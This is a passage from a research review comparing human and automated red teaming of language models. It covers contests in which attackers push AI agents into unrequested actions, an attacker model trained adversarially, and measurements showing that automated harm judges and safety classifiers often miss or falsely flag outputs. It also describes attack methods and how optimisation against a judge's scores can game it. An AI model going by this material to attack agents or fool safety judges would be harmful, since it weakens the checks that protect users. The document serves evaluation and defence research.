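There is too little data on individual challenges to show which kinds of task suit people. On the most popular challenge, the manual solve rate was higher than the automated one, at 33% against 27%, but only about 2% of the 831 users had automated anything. For another challenge, the paper's text gives a typical manual solving time, but its table shows that nobody solved it manually. The paper may be right that people do better where a task needs creativity, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

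Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* why it is difficult to compare human red teamers with automated tools. Human skill varies greatly. An open competition attracts beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, possibly with a script, so an average over all entrants makes people look weaker than a good red teamer would be. The effort behind each attempt also varies. A tool may make hundreds of attempts while a person is still thinking about one, so counting attempts may make the tool look inefficient, while counting hours may make the person look slow.

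They tried to compare human attackers with an automated search tool as fairly as they could, using 29 scenarios in which an attacker had to get an AI agent to do something its user hadn't asked for. More than 500 people had taken part in their competition, for prizes of up to $8,000, and in every scenario at least one of them succeeded. The tool succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries to the target in each.

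The score of 100% to 69% is not decisive, because it compares a crowd with a single run of one tool. If each of 200 people has only a 2% chance of solving a scenario, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The crowd will therefore succeed about 98% of the time, even though each member is a poor attacker. Nasr and colleagues expected the tool to improve considerably with several runs per scenario, because its results varied a lot between runs.

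Only three individuals tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the tool, and the tool beat the other two people. Nasr and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, red teams could not rely entirely on automated methods to find every weakness. Their results support that, since the people collectively solved scenarios that the tool did not, but they don't show that a typical red teamer would do better than the tool.

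### Newer tools and newer targets

By 2026 the balance had shifted, at least for a company with enormous computing resources. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for making a defender fail in a valid way, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. As each side improved, the other trained against a harder opponent.

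OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from a late 2025 competition in which human red teamers had attacked AI agents. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the people when it had to produce a single attack. It did better when it could test its ideas on the target first, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than that. Nasr also co-wrote this paper, so the difference from the 2025 result reflects better attackers rather than a dispute between rival groups.

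This is still a company's account of its own system. Wallace and colleagues also say that the training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, so a team with a free toolkit can't expect the same results. GPT-Red also didn't have to decide which harms to test for, because it was given a goal, such as extracting private data. In the usual set-up, it was also given a fixed place to put its attack.

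The tools available to many teams are closer to a library of known attacks, and these attacks age quickly. For example, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, lists published attack success rates as high as 98%. The method that reached 98% against GPT-4o succeeded only 26% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers rebuilt several well-known techniques as handwritten templates and tried them on frontier models, none of the 40 attempts worked.

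Zero successes in 40 attempts doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success, 40 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The templates were also static, whereas some of the original methods learned from the target's responses. Nasr and colleagues tested one defence that had let through only 2% of a standard set of fixed attacks, but 96% of attacks got through when their search tool could adapt to it. A practitioner who runs an old list of prompts against a new model and finds nothing has learned very little about how safe the model is. That may be one reason some people find their tools useless while OpenAI reports such success with its own.

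Skilled people adapt too, but they are expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence for AI agents, researchers hired seven expert red teamers through a specialist company. They worked for 144 hours in total and cost about $20,000, or nearly $140 an hour. They covered 42 combinations of a task and an attack goal, at a little under $500 each. At that price, few teams could repeat the exercise after every change to a model.

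In one study, researchers pooled attacks that had worked for people with attacks from two automated methods, then replayed them all against six models. Once a person has invented a good attack, a tool can try it on every later version, so people might not have to repeat the work by hand. The attack will lose its value, though, as developers learn to block it.

### Finding new kinds of harm

The best automated tools now have an advantage over people when someone has set the goal and a program can check whether the attack reached it. The evidence is recent and comes largely from OpenAI, but it is what one would expect from a task that rewards thousands of attempts. Automatic checks still need some human supervision. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, human judges had to rule on appeals because the automatic scoring sometimes failed.

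Many practitioners think people are better at discovering something new, which could mean a new attack or a new kind of harm. A new attack is a new way of causing a harm already on the list, such as theft of private data. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red invents such attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy from their search tool, though they say they only glanced. Even if a tool does invent attacks, it has not necessarily found a new kind of harm, which is one that nobody had thought to put on the list.

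*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) states as background, without measuring it, that manual red teaming "remains critical for surfacing new attack vectors and vulnerabilities". That claim is mostly about attacks, rather than choosing what to test. The human victories in the 29 scenarios don't show how well people choose what to test either, because the organisers had chosen every goal beforehand.

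Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had studied how ordinary users tried to manipulate a social chatbot. He and his team started without fixed categories, read the users' discussions, and sorted what they found into six types of risk. Another interviewee had fixed 22 categories before testing began. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that a fixed list keeps a test aligned with its aims but may overlook unexpected harms, while sorting the material afterwards can catch them but requires more subjective decisions. The older people's lasting loss of trust and the confusion over the therapy questionnaires were also discovered because somebody had paid attention to users.

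These cases show that people can find harms that no existing list covered. Nobody tried a tool on the same material, so we don't know whether one would have missed them. A language model could sort forum posts or survey answers into types of risk, and it might pick up something that a tired researcher had skipped. But someone would have to collect the posts and answers first, which a tool that only sends prompts to a chatbot doesn't do.

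A direct test of whether people are better than tools at finding new kinds of harm would give both the same product, with no list of harms, and ask independent reviewers which findings were real and new. Mulla, Nasr, Wallace and their colleagues all fixed the goals in advance, so their comparisons do not test this. The belief that people are better is therefore based on a few good examples and a lot of professional opinion.

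## Measuring how accurate automated harm judges are

Researchers have tested the complaint that automated judges are inaccurate much more directly than the belief that people are better at finding new kinds of harm. The measured accuracy varies widely between studies, and much of the variation comes from which outputs the researchers chose to label. In one study, even the worst of eight judges agreed with the human labels on 92% of outputs. In another, four judges did little better than chance.

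### Borrowed definitions of harm

Wan and colleagues base their complaint about unstated harm criteria on a review of 76 papers on red teaming language models. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left the decision to the model that judged the outputs, with some papers combining these approaches. Another 23 gave no definition. Sixty-six of the papers reported an attack success rate, but for many of them, a reader would have to look up a classifier's list of harms or an LLM judge's prompt to find out what counted as success.

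Only 13 of the papers used human annotation for judging, while 39 used safety classifiers, 35 used LLM judges and 14 used phrase matching. These counts cover academic papers that call their work red teaming, so they leave out company reports and many jailbreak studies.

### Eight judges on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same outputs to find out how much the choice of judge matters. They put 520 harmful requests from AdvBench to two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two attacks on each model. One researcher labelled all 1,040 responses to one attack without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted 48 as harmful.

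The judges were a phrase matcher, three safety classifiers and four prompts for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two of the prompts asked for a score and two for a yes or no, and one of each kind stated criteria for harm. Precision and sensitivity in this table follow from the misses and false alarms that the paper reports:

| Judge | Outputs flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Sensitivity | Kappa |
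|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 39 | 83% | 81% | .81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 69% | 94% | .79 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 50 | 38 | 76% | 79% | .76 |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 65 | 41 | 63% | 85% | .71 |
| Phrase matching | 68 | 41 | 60% | 85% | .69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 82% | 56% | .65 |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 48 | 32 | 67% | 67% | .65 |
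| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 22% | 27% | .21 |

The share of outputs a judge flags is a poor measure of its accuracy. OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.6% of the outputs, close to the 4.6% that the researcher labelled harmful, but only 13 of its 58 flags were correct, and it missed 35 of the 48 harmful outputs. Llama Guard 3 was far more accurate even though its rate of 6.3% was further from the researcher's. It made 65 flags, of which 45 were correct, and missed only three harmful outputs. GPT-4o, when prompted for a score without stated criteria, matched the researcher's rate exactly because its 16 misses offset its 16 false alarms.

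Raw agreement is just as misleading here. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92% of the outputs, but a judge that labeled every output harmless would have agreed on 95%.

Some of OpenAI Moderation's errors have simple causes. It evaluates the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Of its 35 misses, 23 were responses to requests for misinformation, which is not on its list of harms. The researchers also tried a toxic-language classifier but dropped it from the comparison. It flagged three outputs, none of them among the 48, because harmful instructions can be written in polite language.

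The cutoff for a score can matter as much as the choice of judge. One scoring prompt used a scale from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some of the reviewed papers do, gave 1.3%. The other prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, gave between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff the researchers tried, because its scores clustered at the two ends.

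The automated judges also gave conflicting results about which model was more vulnerable. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier's rates were 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, which makes Llama-2 look more vulnerable, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation's rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, a significant difference in the opposite direction.

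Both gaps came from errors that were unevenly split between the two models. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 harmful outputs from Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 from Llama-3, and most of those it missed were things like fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation raised 11 false alarms on Llama-2 and 34 on Llama-3, nearly all of the 34 on refusals. A researcher who used only one of these judges could have published either conclusion, depending on which judge they used.

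Large differences in measured success rates are safer to rely on. All eight judges rated the study's other attack as more successful, by 58 to 91 percentage points, so a researcher comparing the two attacks would have reached the same conclusion with any judge. Nobody labelled the second attack's outputs by hand, so the size of the true gap is unknown.

The ranking in the table may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one English dataset, two old models and one annotator. With only 48 harmful outputs, a measured sensitivity of 56% could plausibly reflect a true value between about 42% and 69%. Llama Guard 3 ran without the list of hazards in its official prompt, and the HarmBench classifier read only the first 1,500 characters of each response. The two prompts that stated criteria did better than their counterparts that didn't, but they differed in other ways too.

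### Judges tested on flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. The researchers used five attacks to put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models, and compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 outputs. They labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and used a commercial labelling service for the other 4,272. The service's labellers first had to pass a ten-example quiz, and when the researchers reviewed 90 assignments, they found 95% agreement on which outputs were harmful.

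The researchers suspected that judges do well in ordinary checks because those checks use ordinary outputs. An attack can distort a reply, for example by garbling it (attack shift). Models also write in different styles, so a judge that works on one model's replies may fail on another's (model shift). Some subjects, such as subtle propaganda, are probably harder to judge than others, such as explicit violence (data shift).

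To measure these effects, the researchers drew a sample of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time. On replies to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma 27B, a larger model. The paper gives the average accuracy across all the judges as 53% in one place and 57% in another.

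Moving the cutoff didn't help much. Depending on the attack, a judge called JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful output from Llama-3.1-8B above a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all the judges were wrong.

For these figures, a version of StrongREJECT first scored all the outputs, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. Most attacks fail, so the labellers would otherwise have spent most of their time on obvious refusals. But this filtering strongly affects measured accuracy. On a balanced sample chosen this way, StrongREJECT itself would score exactly 50% however good it was, because it had flagged every output and half of them were harmless. Any judge that makes similar mistakes will also score near 50%. The sample can't show how many harmful outputs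 StrongREJECT missed.

The paper's summary of the labels appears to swap two percentages. It gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The ratings also support the counts. Labellers rated outputs from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful, and the paper notes that each higher rating was rarer than the one below, so harmful outputs could not have made up more than 60% of the sample.

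Only about 22% of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful according to the human labels. This is a serious problem for any study that counts such flags as successful attacks, but the 22% figure isn't StrongREJECT's precision in general. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives even a good judge many chances to wrongly flag an output.

In Wan and colleagues' study, which labelled every output, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 harmful outputs, so most of the difficulty lay in about a tenth of the material. The published counts also show roughly how each judge did on those 112, because they limit how many errors all eight could have shared. Llama Guard 3 missed only three harmful outputs, so at most three got past all eight judges. The unanimous group contained nine harmful outputs, so at least six of the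 ten that every judge flagged were harmful, and at most four were false alarms. The judges therefore shared at most seven errors, and the HarmBench classifier's other errors, 20 or more, must be among the contested outputs.

By this calculation, it was right on about 80% of them, much worse than its 97% over the whole set but much better than a coin toss. OpenAI Moderation was right on about a third at most. Hard cases therefore explain part of the gap between the two studies, but probably not all. The models, attacks and labelling rules also differed, and a balanced sample of one judge's flags is a harder test than a set of outputs on which any of eight judges disagreed.

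Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six published judges on two sets of human-labelled responses and got much better results than the coin-toss study. On 400 responses that included refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with people on 92% and the HarmBench classifier on 88%. On the other set, 330 responses with no refusals, JADES agreed with people on 95%. High percentages on this set can be misleading, because only 73 of the responses were successful attacks and a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 78%. An LLM judge called JailbreakBench scored 85.5%, but only 55 of the 85 responses it flagged were successful attacks.

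Each of Mu's two datasets came from a team that had also built one of the six judges, so each dataset could favour its own team's judge. JADES ranked first on both, including the one its team didn't create. The target models were again old, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4o mini.

### How attacks collect a judge's mistakes

Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. An attack that makes many attempts at one request therefore has many chances to set off a false alarm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless output with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K attempts is:

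1 − (1 − f)^K

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% after 50 attempts and more than 99% after 500. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a judge that misreads one refusal may misread every refusal with the same wording. The real figures will therefore differ, though more attempts still mean more false alarms.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack made up to 10,000 attempts. It samples many replies and keeps the one that a judge scores as most likely to be harmful. Although it wasn't designed to fool judges, it collects replies that the judge wrongly scores as harmful along with the real failures, and has no way to separate the two.

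Another attack in the study used a judge's scores to decide how to change its prompt. Such an attack keeps any change that raises the score. A change may raise it either by making the reply more harmful or by adding something that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. If the second kind of change is easier to find, the score will rise while the reply stays harmless.

The study offers some evidence that attacks don't steadily produce more harmful outputs as they progress. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat, and the judges' scores showed no consistent rise. But people rated only the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged. As the researchers note, this filter had already removed most refusals from the early stages, so the ratings started high and had less room to rise.

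False alarms can also change which attack looks best. The researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, and in their main example Best-of-N fell from the highest rate to the lowest. This adjustment corrects for false alarms but can't account for harmful outputs the judge missed, so it gives stronger evidence that the original ranking was wrong than that the new rates are accurate.

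They also recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being correct, at least one of five would be correct about 70% of the time, compared with 22% for a tool that ends its attack at the first flag.

### When success rates are comparable

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates may measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft compare this to a flawed drug trial that sets two-year survival on a new treatment against three-year survival on the old one. They found the same problem in a well-known jailbreak paper, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 outputs per request to choose from, while the older one had only one.

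If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply each time, sending it 392 times will get at least one about 98% of the time. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the original study on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the success credited to clever attacks came from repeated attempts.

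If the success rates do measure the same thing, errors by the judge can still distort the comparison. The rate that a judge will report on average is:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The harm rate measured by an automated judge includes both the harmful outputs it catches and its false alarms. Suppose two systems each give harmful replies half the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system's outputs, and a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the second's. It is right on 80% of outputs for each system, yet it flags 46% of the first system's outputs and 60% of the second's. Checking that a judge is equally accurate on two systems is therefore not enough to compare their harm rates, because the mix of errors also affects the result.

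Chouldechova and colleagues found signs in published work that a judge's accuracy can vary between target models. One team noted that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. The same team's rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing their order. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers report a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each attack.

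The formula also shows how poorly an error-prone judge can measure absolute risk. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its combination of several judges passes 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. If those error rates applied throughout, a system that gave hazardous responses 10% of the time would get a reported rate of 42%, and one that gave them 20% of the time would get only 47%.

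The benchmark's developers chose a combination of judges that keeps misses low, which tends to raise false alarms. They warn that the benchmark's unsafe-response rates are not precise estimates, and compare each system with a fixed reference using the same judges. The comparison should cancel some of the judges' error, but not all of it if they do worse on some systems or attacks than on others.

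When a study counts only the attacks that pass a threshold, a judge's misses can exclude an attack entirely. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested models from several leading companies and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields. If an attack worked 80% of the time, and the judge missed one success in ten but raised no false alarms, the reported rate would be 72% and the attack wouldn't count as universal. Timm and colleagues report their evaluator's error rates by field and by model, so readers can see where misses are most likely.

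### Mistakes and different criteria

Some disagreements between automated judges and people are plain mistakes by the judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives two examples. In one, a prompt asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and the model instead warned parents that the detergent could kill. A phrase matcher counted this as a successful attack because the reply lacked a standard refusal. In the other, a prompt asked how to secretly mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices, and the model instead explained how to investigate a compromised wallet. An LLM judge also counted this as a success. Both verdicts seem wrong under any plausible harm criterion.

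Other disagreements remain even when nobody has made a mistake. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked (compliance) from whether the output could cause harm (consequence), two questions that judges tend to mix. In their own labeling, they weighed the two by severity. For requests about weapons or hacking, they counted any steps towards the goal as harmful, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, they counted only output that could cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes.

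Even with these rules, a few cases look odd at first. One model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce, and the annotator labelled the attack a failure. Another answered a request for fake news with a story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o prompt treated it as a parody. A team worried about violent content in a children's app might prefer to have the story flagged.

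The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* mostly record whether the model complied. An attempt at malicious code could count as harmful even if the code didn't run, and partial answers full of warnings counted too. The paper cites earlier work in which many apparent jailbreaks turned out to contain invented or useless instructions. If only outputs that could help someone cause harm were counted, some of the 1,437 harmful outputs would probably be excluded, and the share of StrongREJECT's flags that are correct would fall below 22%.

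A model can also comply without doing harm. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 supposedly harmful requests they had used and found some that asked for tips on using adult dating apps or about how adult websites charge their subscribers. They thought complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category and treated them as a sign of danger. A more accurate judge of compliance wouldn't fix this problem, because some of the requests weren't harmful.

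Two people can also differ in how strictly they judge harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. They agreed on 93%, with a kappa of .66. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that 93 pairs were marked by both, 68 by only the first annotator and 10 by only the second. Most of their disagreement therefore came from the first annotator being stricter, rather than from the two ranking the responses differently.

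A Gemini model that judged the same pairs marked 163 as harmful. Its kappa was .83 with the first annotator and .67 with the second. The same verdicts would make it look like a good judge or a mediocre one, depending on which annotator the researchers had hired.

Writing a team's own criterion into the judge's instructions may not help much. Alloula and colleagues gave judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, new definitions of safety that should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Leaving out the definition made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the judges were mostly applying a standard they had learned in training.

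The judges could follow unfamiliar rules in other tests. When the new definition made ball sports the only unsafe subject, most of them classified every example correctly. When the researchers kept the safety rules but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", a new definition changed the judges' verdicts more than twice as often. The main tests used requests, but the researchers report similar results for replies. A team with an unusual criterion might therefore get better verdicts by leaving the word "safe" out of the prompt, though it would still have to check them.

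### Newer models as judges

Many of the judges in these studies are old, so their error rates may be higher than those of current judges. Some newer results are good. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. A person who couldn't see its verdicts labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and the person and the judge agreed closely on harmful compliance (kappa = .86). The researchers also ran a phrase matcher, which labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones.

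Newer models sometimes agree less with human labels than older ones do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four judges on 200 responses, 112 of which people had labelled unsafe. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91% and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 82%. With 200 responses, a gap of 11 points is unlikely to be chance. Sonnet 5 may have made more mistakes or applied a different standard from the annotators, and it's impossible to tell which from the percentage alone.

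The overall figure also doesn't show that 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors were misses and only one was a false alarm. Its sensitivity was 88% and its specificity 99%. The researchers concluded that their harm rates were slightly too low. That is a minor flaw for ranking training methods, which was their purpose, but someone who wants to catch every dangerous reply would miss about one in eight.

Agreement between automated judges can't replace a comparison with people. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that GPT-4o agreed with one human annotator on 86% of 400 outputs. GPT-4o agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 90% of the same outputs, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 92% of the 369 for which that comparison was available. Checking GPT-4o only against other models would have made it look more reliable than the comparison with a person did.

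The choice of judge model matters most among small models, which many teams use because they are cheap to run. Davis and colleagues gave identical judging instructions to three recent models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. For one attack, the reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending only on which model judged it.

To fix this, they break the judgement into smaller steps. One model receives only the reply and infers what request it would answer, ignoring anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. If the reply has no substance, the attack has failed. Otherwise, a model writes five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something slightly different. For each decoy, a model then decides whether the reconstructed request, the decoy or neither asks for the same thing as the original. The attack counts as successful only if the reconstructed request wins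 most of the five comparisons.

This method narrowed the range for the same attack from 82 percentage points to 12. It also had the lowest average error against human labels among the methods tested, but the researchers left out classifiers already trained on those labels. The method measures only compliance, and it is designed to avoid false alarms even though this means more misses. The judge may pass a reply that reveals something dangerous without fully answering the request, because such a reply can leave too little to reconstruct.

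## Harms that need human or expert judgement

An automated judge usually receives a request and a reply, and often nothing else. That is enough to identify a racial slur. Other harms depend on facts outside the text, such as who will read it, which country's law applies, or whether a chemical reaction would work. For these, practitioners want a reviewer who knows the missing facts, and the right person depends on the harm:

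| Harm | What the text alone may not show | Suitable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A poor reply to someone in distress | How a vulnerable person would take it, and what it should have included | Clinician |
| Content that harms one group of users | What those users know, and how they would react | Members of the group, or people who work with them |
| Offence or bad advice in another language | How the wording sounds locally | Native speaker |
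| A reply that may break the law | Which law applies, and its exceptions | Lawyer |
| Dangerous technical instructions | Whether they would work | Scientist or security specialist |
| Harm that builds up over a conversation | What came before | Any of these people, with the whole conversation |

CSET (2024) also expected that organisations automating their red teaming would still need subject experts, depending on what they were testing. It reached this view after a red teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where a team of judges spent the whole weekend evaluating every submitted report by hand.

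### Replies to people in distress

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a case study in which Microsoft's AI Red Team tested a chatbot's replies to distressed users. Testers held long conversations in which they played someone who had lost a loved one, someone looking for mental health advice, or someone who intended to harm themselves. Such users aren't trying to break the chatbot, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches them by accident than when an attacker deliberately provokes it.

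A reply to a suicidal person can be polite, accurate and free of anything on a list of harms, yet not include a number to call. Clinicians are more likely to notice the omission because they know what a good reply would include.

To pass on some of this knowledge, the red team worked with Microsoft Research and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testers. The guidelines cover the information a tester needs to set up each scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the harm a user could suffer, sorted by severity. They were unfinished when the paper came out. Testers who aren't clinicians could use them, and in principle an LLM judge could too. The case study shows what experts contribute but doesn't measure how much it helps, because Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the chatbot performed or whether two testers using the guidelines would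 agree.

Omissions are also a problem in ordinary medical advice. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which five open-source models judged answers to 270 medical questions on eight aspects of safety. The models' raw agreement with human annotators ranged from 68% to 99%, and one model agreed with them 89% of the time on whether content was missing. The paper still leaves open whether an LLM judge can match a skilled clinician in judging whether a free-form answer is complete.

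### Schoolchildren, older people and therapy users

Ren and colleagues interviewed a product manager of school software whose main concern was misleading content. An adult might recognise a loose explanation of gravity as a simplification, while a ten-year-old might take it literally and have to unlearn it later. A teacher would know which misunderstandings are common at that age. A judge that isn't given the reader's age can only assess the explanation for a typical reader. Similarly, the text of a false weather alert would not reveal the loss of trust that the contractor's team found among older people.

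Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that most of the practitioners they interviewed assessed risk for a general population, without considering groups such as teenagers or older adults. The contractor's company recruited users for its tests, but it chose aggressive ones to carry out disruptive attacks alongside the professional red teamers. These users may be good at provoking failures, but they can't tell the company how a confused or frightened user would react to one.

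Experts can't always predict how users will respond to a chatbot. One therapy company found this when its chatbot's questionnaires confused users. The psychologists who helped train and test the chatbot knew what the questionnaires measured but not how generative AI worked, and only the users could say what it was like to receive a long form from a chatbot.

Because the company shortened the questionnaires, clinicians also need to assess the shorter versions. A questionnaire that measures anxiety well at full length may do so less well with half the items removed, and users can't judge that. A product like this needs review by both clinicians and users, probably more than once.

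Testing with real users also creates responsibilities that role play does not. When a test user showed signs of distress, the therapy company first offered a face-to-face conversation and then arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The engineer Ren and colleagues interviewed there saw this as a duty, because the users were helping the company test its system.

### Language and culture

A good translation would be enough to show that the English and Chinese answers about phones and eyesight gave conflicting advice, but translation can hide other problems. A research engineer in South Korea told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that "that's a good question" is a common reply in English but sounds strange in Korean. The phrase is harmless, but the knowledge that makes it sound odd to a Korean speaker would also help them notice a reply that is patronising or insulting in Korean but looks innocent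 in English.

When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that refusals and resistance to attacks transferred surprisingly well between languages, although the later stages of training had used only English. But all four languages are widely written, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for languages with less training data. They also wanted tests that redefine harm for different political and cultural settings, which translating prompts does not do.

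Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a large test of this kind in late 2024. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), over 350 participants in nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes, in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that no single party could test across so many languages and cultures. Other people then had to verify what the red teamers judged harmful. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes this work as slow and labour-intensive, partly because annotators had to be proficient in English and their regional language.

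*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK compared people with an LLM judge. Each institute had people review the responses in its own language and check how well the judge had done. They concluded that the judge showed promise as a baseline but that human oversight was still necessary, especially for "subtle/mixed-signal harms". Some of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees also had trouble with mixed replies, such as one that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful answer.

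*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies of LLM judges outside English. In one 2024 study, a GPT-4 model agreed with human raters at an average kappa of 0.49 when choosing the better of two replies, but only 0.31 when scoring replies one at a time. Agreement was particularly low for Bengali and Odia. The judge still ranked the models in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is an identical order.

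Such a judge may therefore be good enough to compare models but too unreliable to decide whether a particular reply in Odia is acceptable, which is usually what a red team needs to know. Newer judges may do better. But the review also lists studies that never compared their judge's verdicts with people's, so a team can't assume anyone has checked a judge in the language it is testing.

### Legal questions

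Two of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees could not decide whether a model violates copyright when it supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. One of them, a doctoral student in Germany, had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels didn't match his understanding of the law. He may well have been right, but both he and the people he was correcting were computer scientists. A lawyer could have identified the wrong labels, and the other prompts would have stayed in the test.

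Another interviewee, a researcher working abroad, was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. The prompts alone weren't enough to decide, since a question about cannabis reads the same wherever the user lives.

A lawyer can state the rule on cannabis for each country where the product is sold, and the team can add those rules to the judge's instructions, so the lawyer doesn't need to read every reply. Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that the judge may ignore a rule that conflicts with its usual standard, so the team would need to check that the judge's verdicts change from one country to another. Legality also doesn't settle every question about harm, because lawful advice on cannabis could still be bad for a fourteen-year-old.

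### Whether dangerous instructions would work

A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that machines can't reliably judge answers on some subjects, such as how to make poison gas, because a professional has to assess whether they are accurate. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise say that only experts can accurately evaluate output on highly specialised subjects, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

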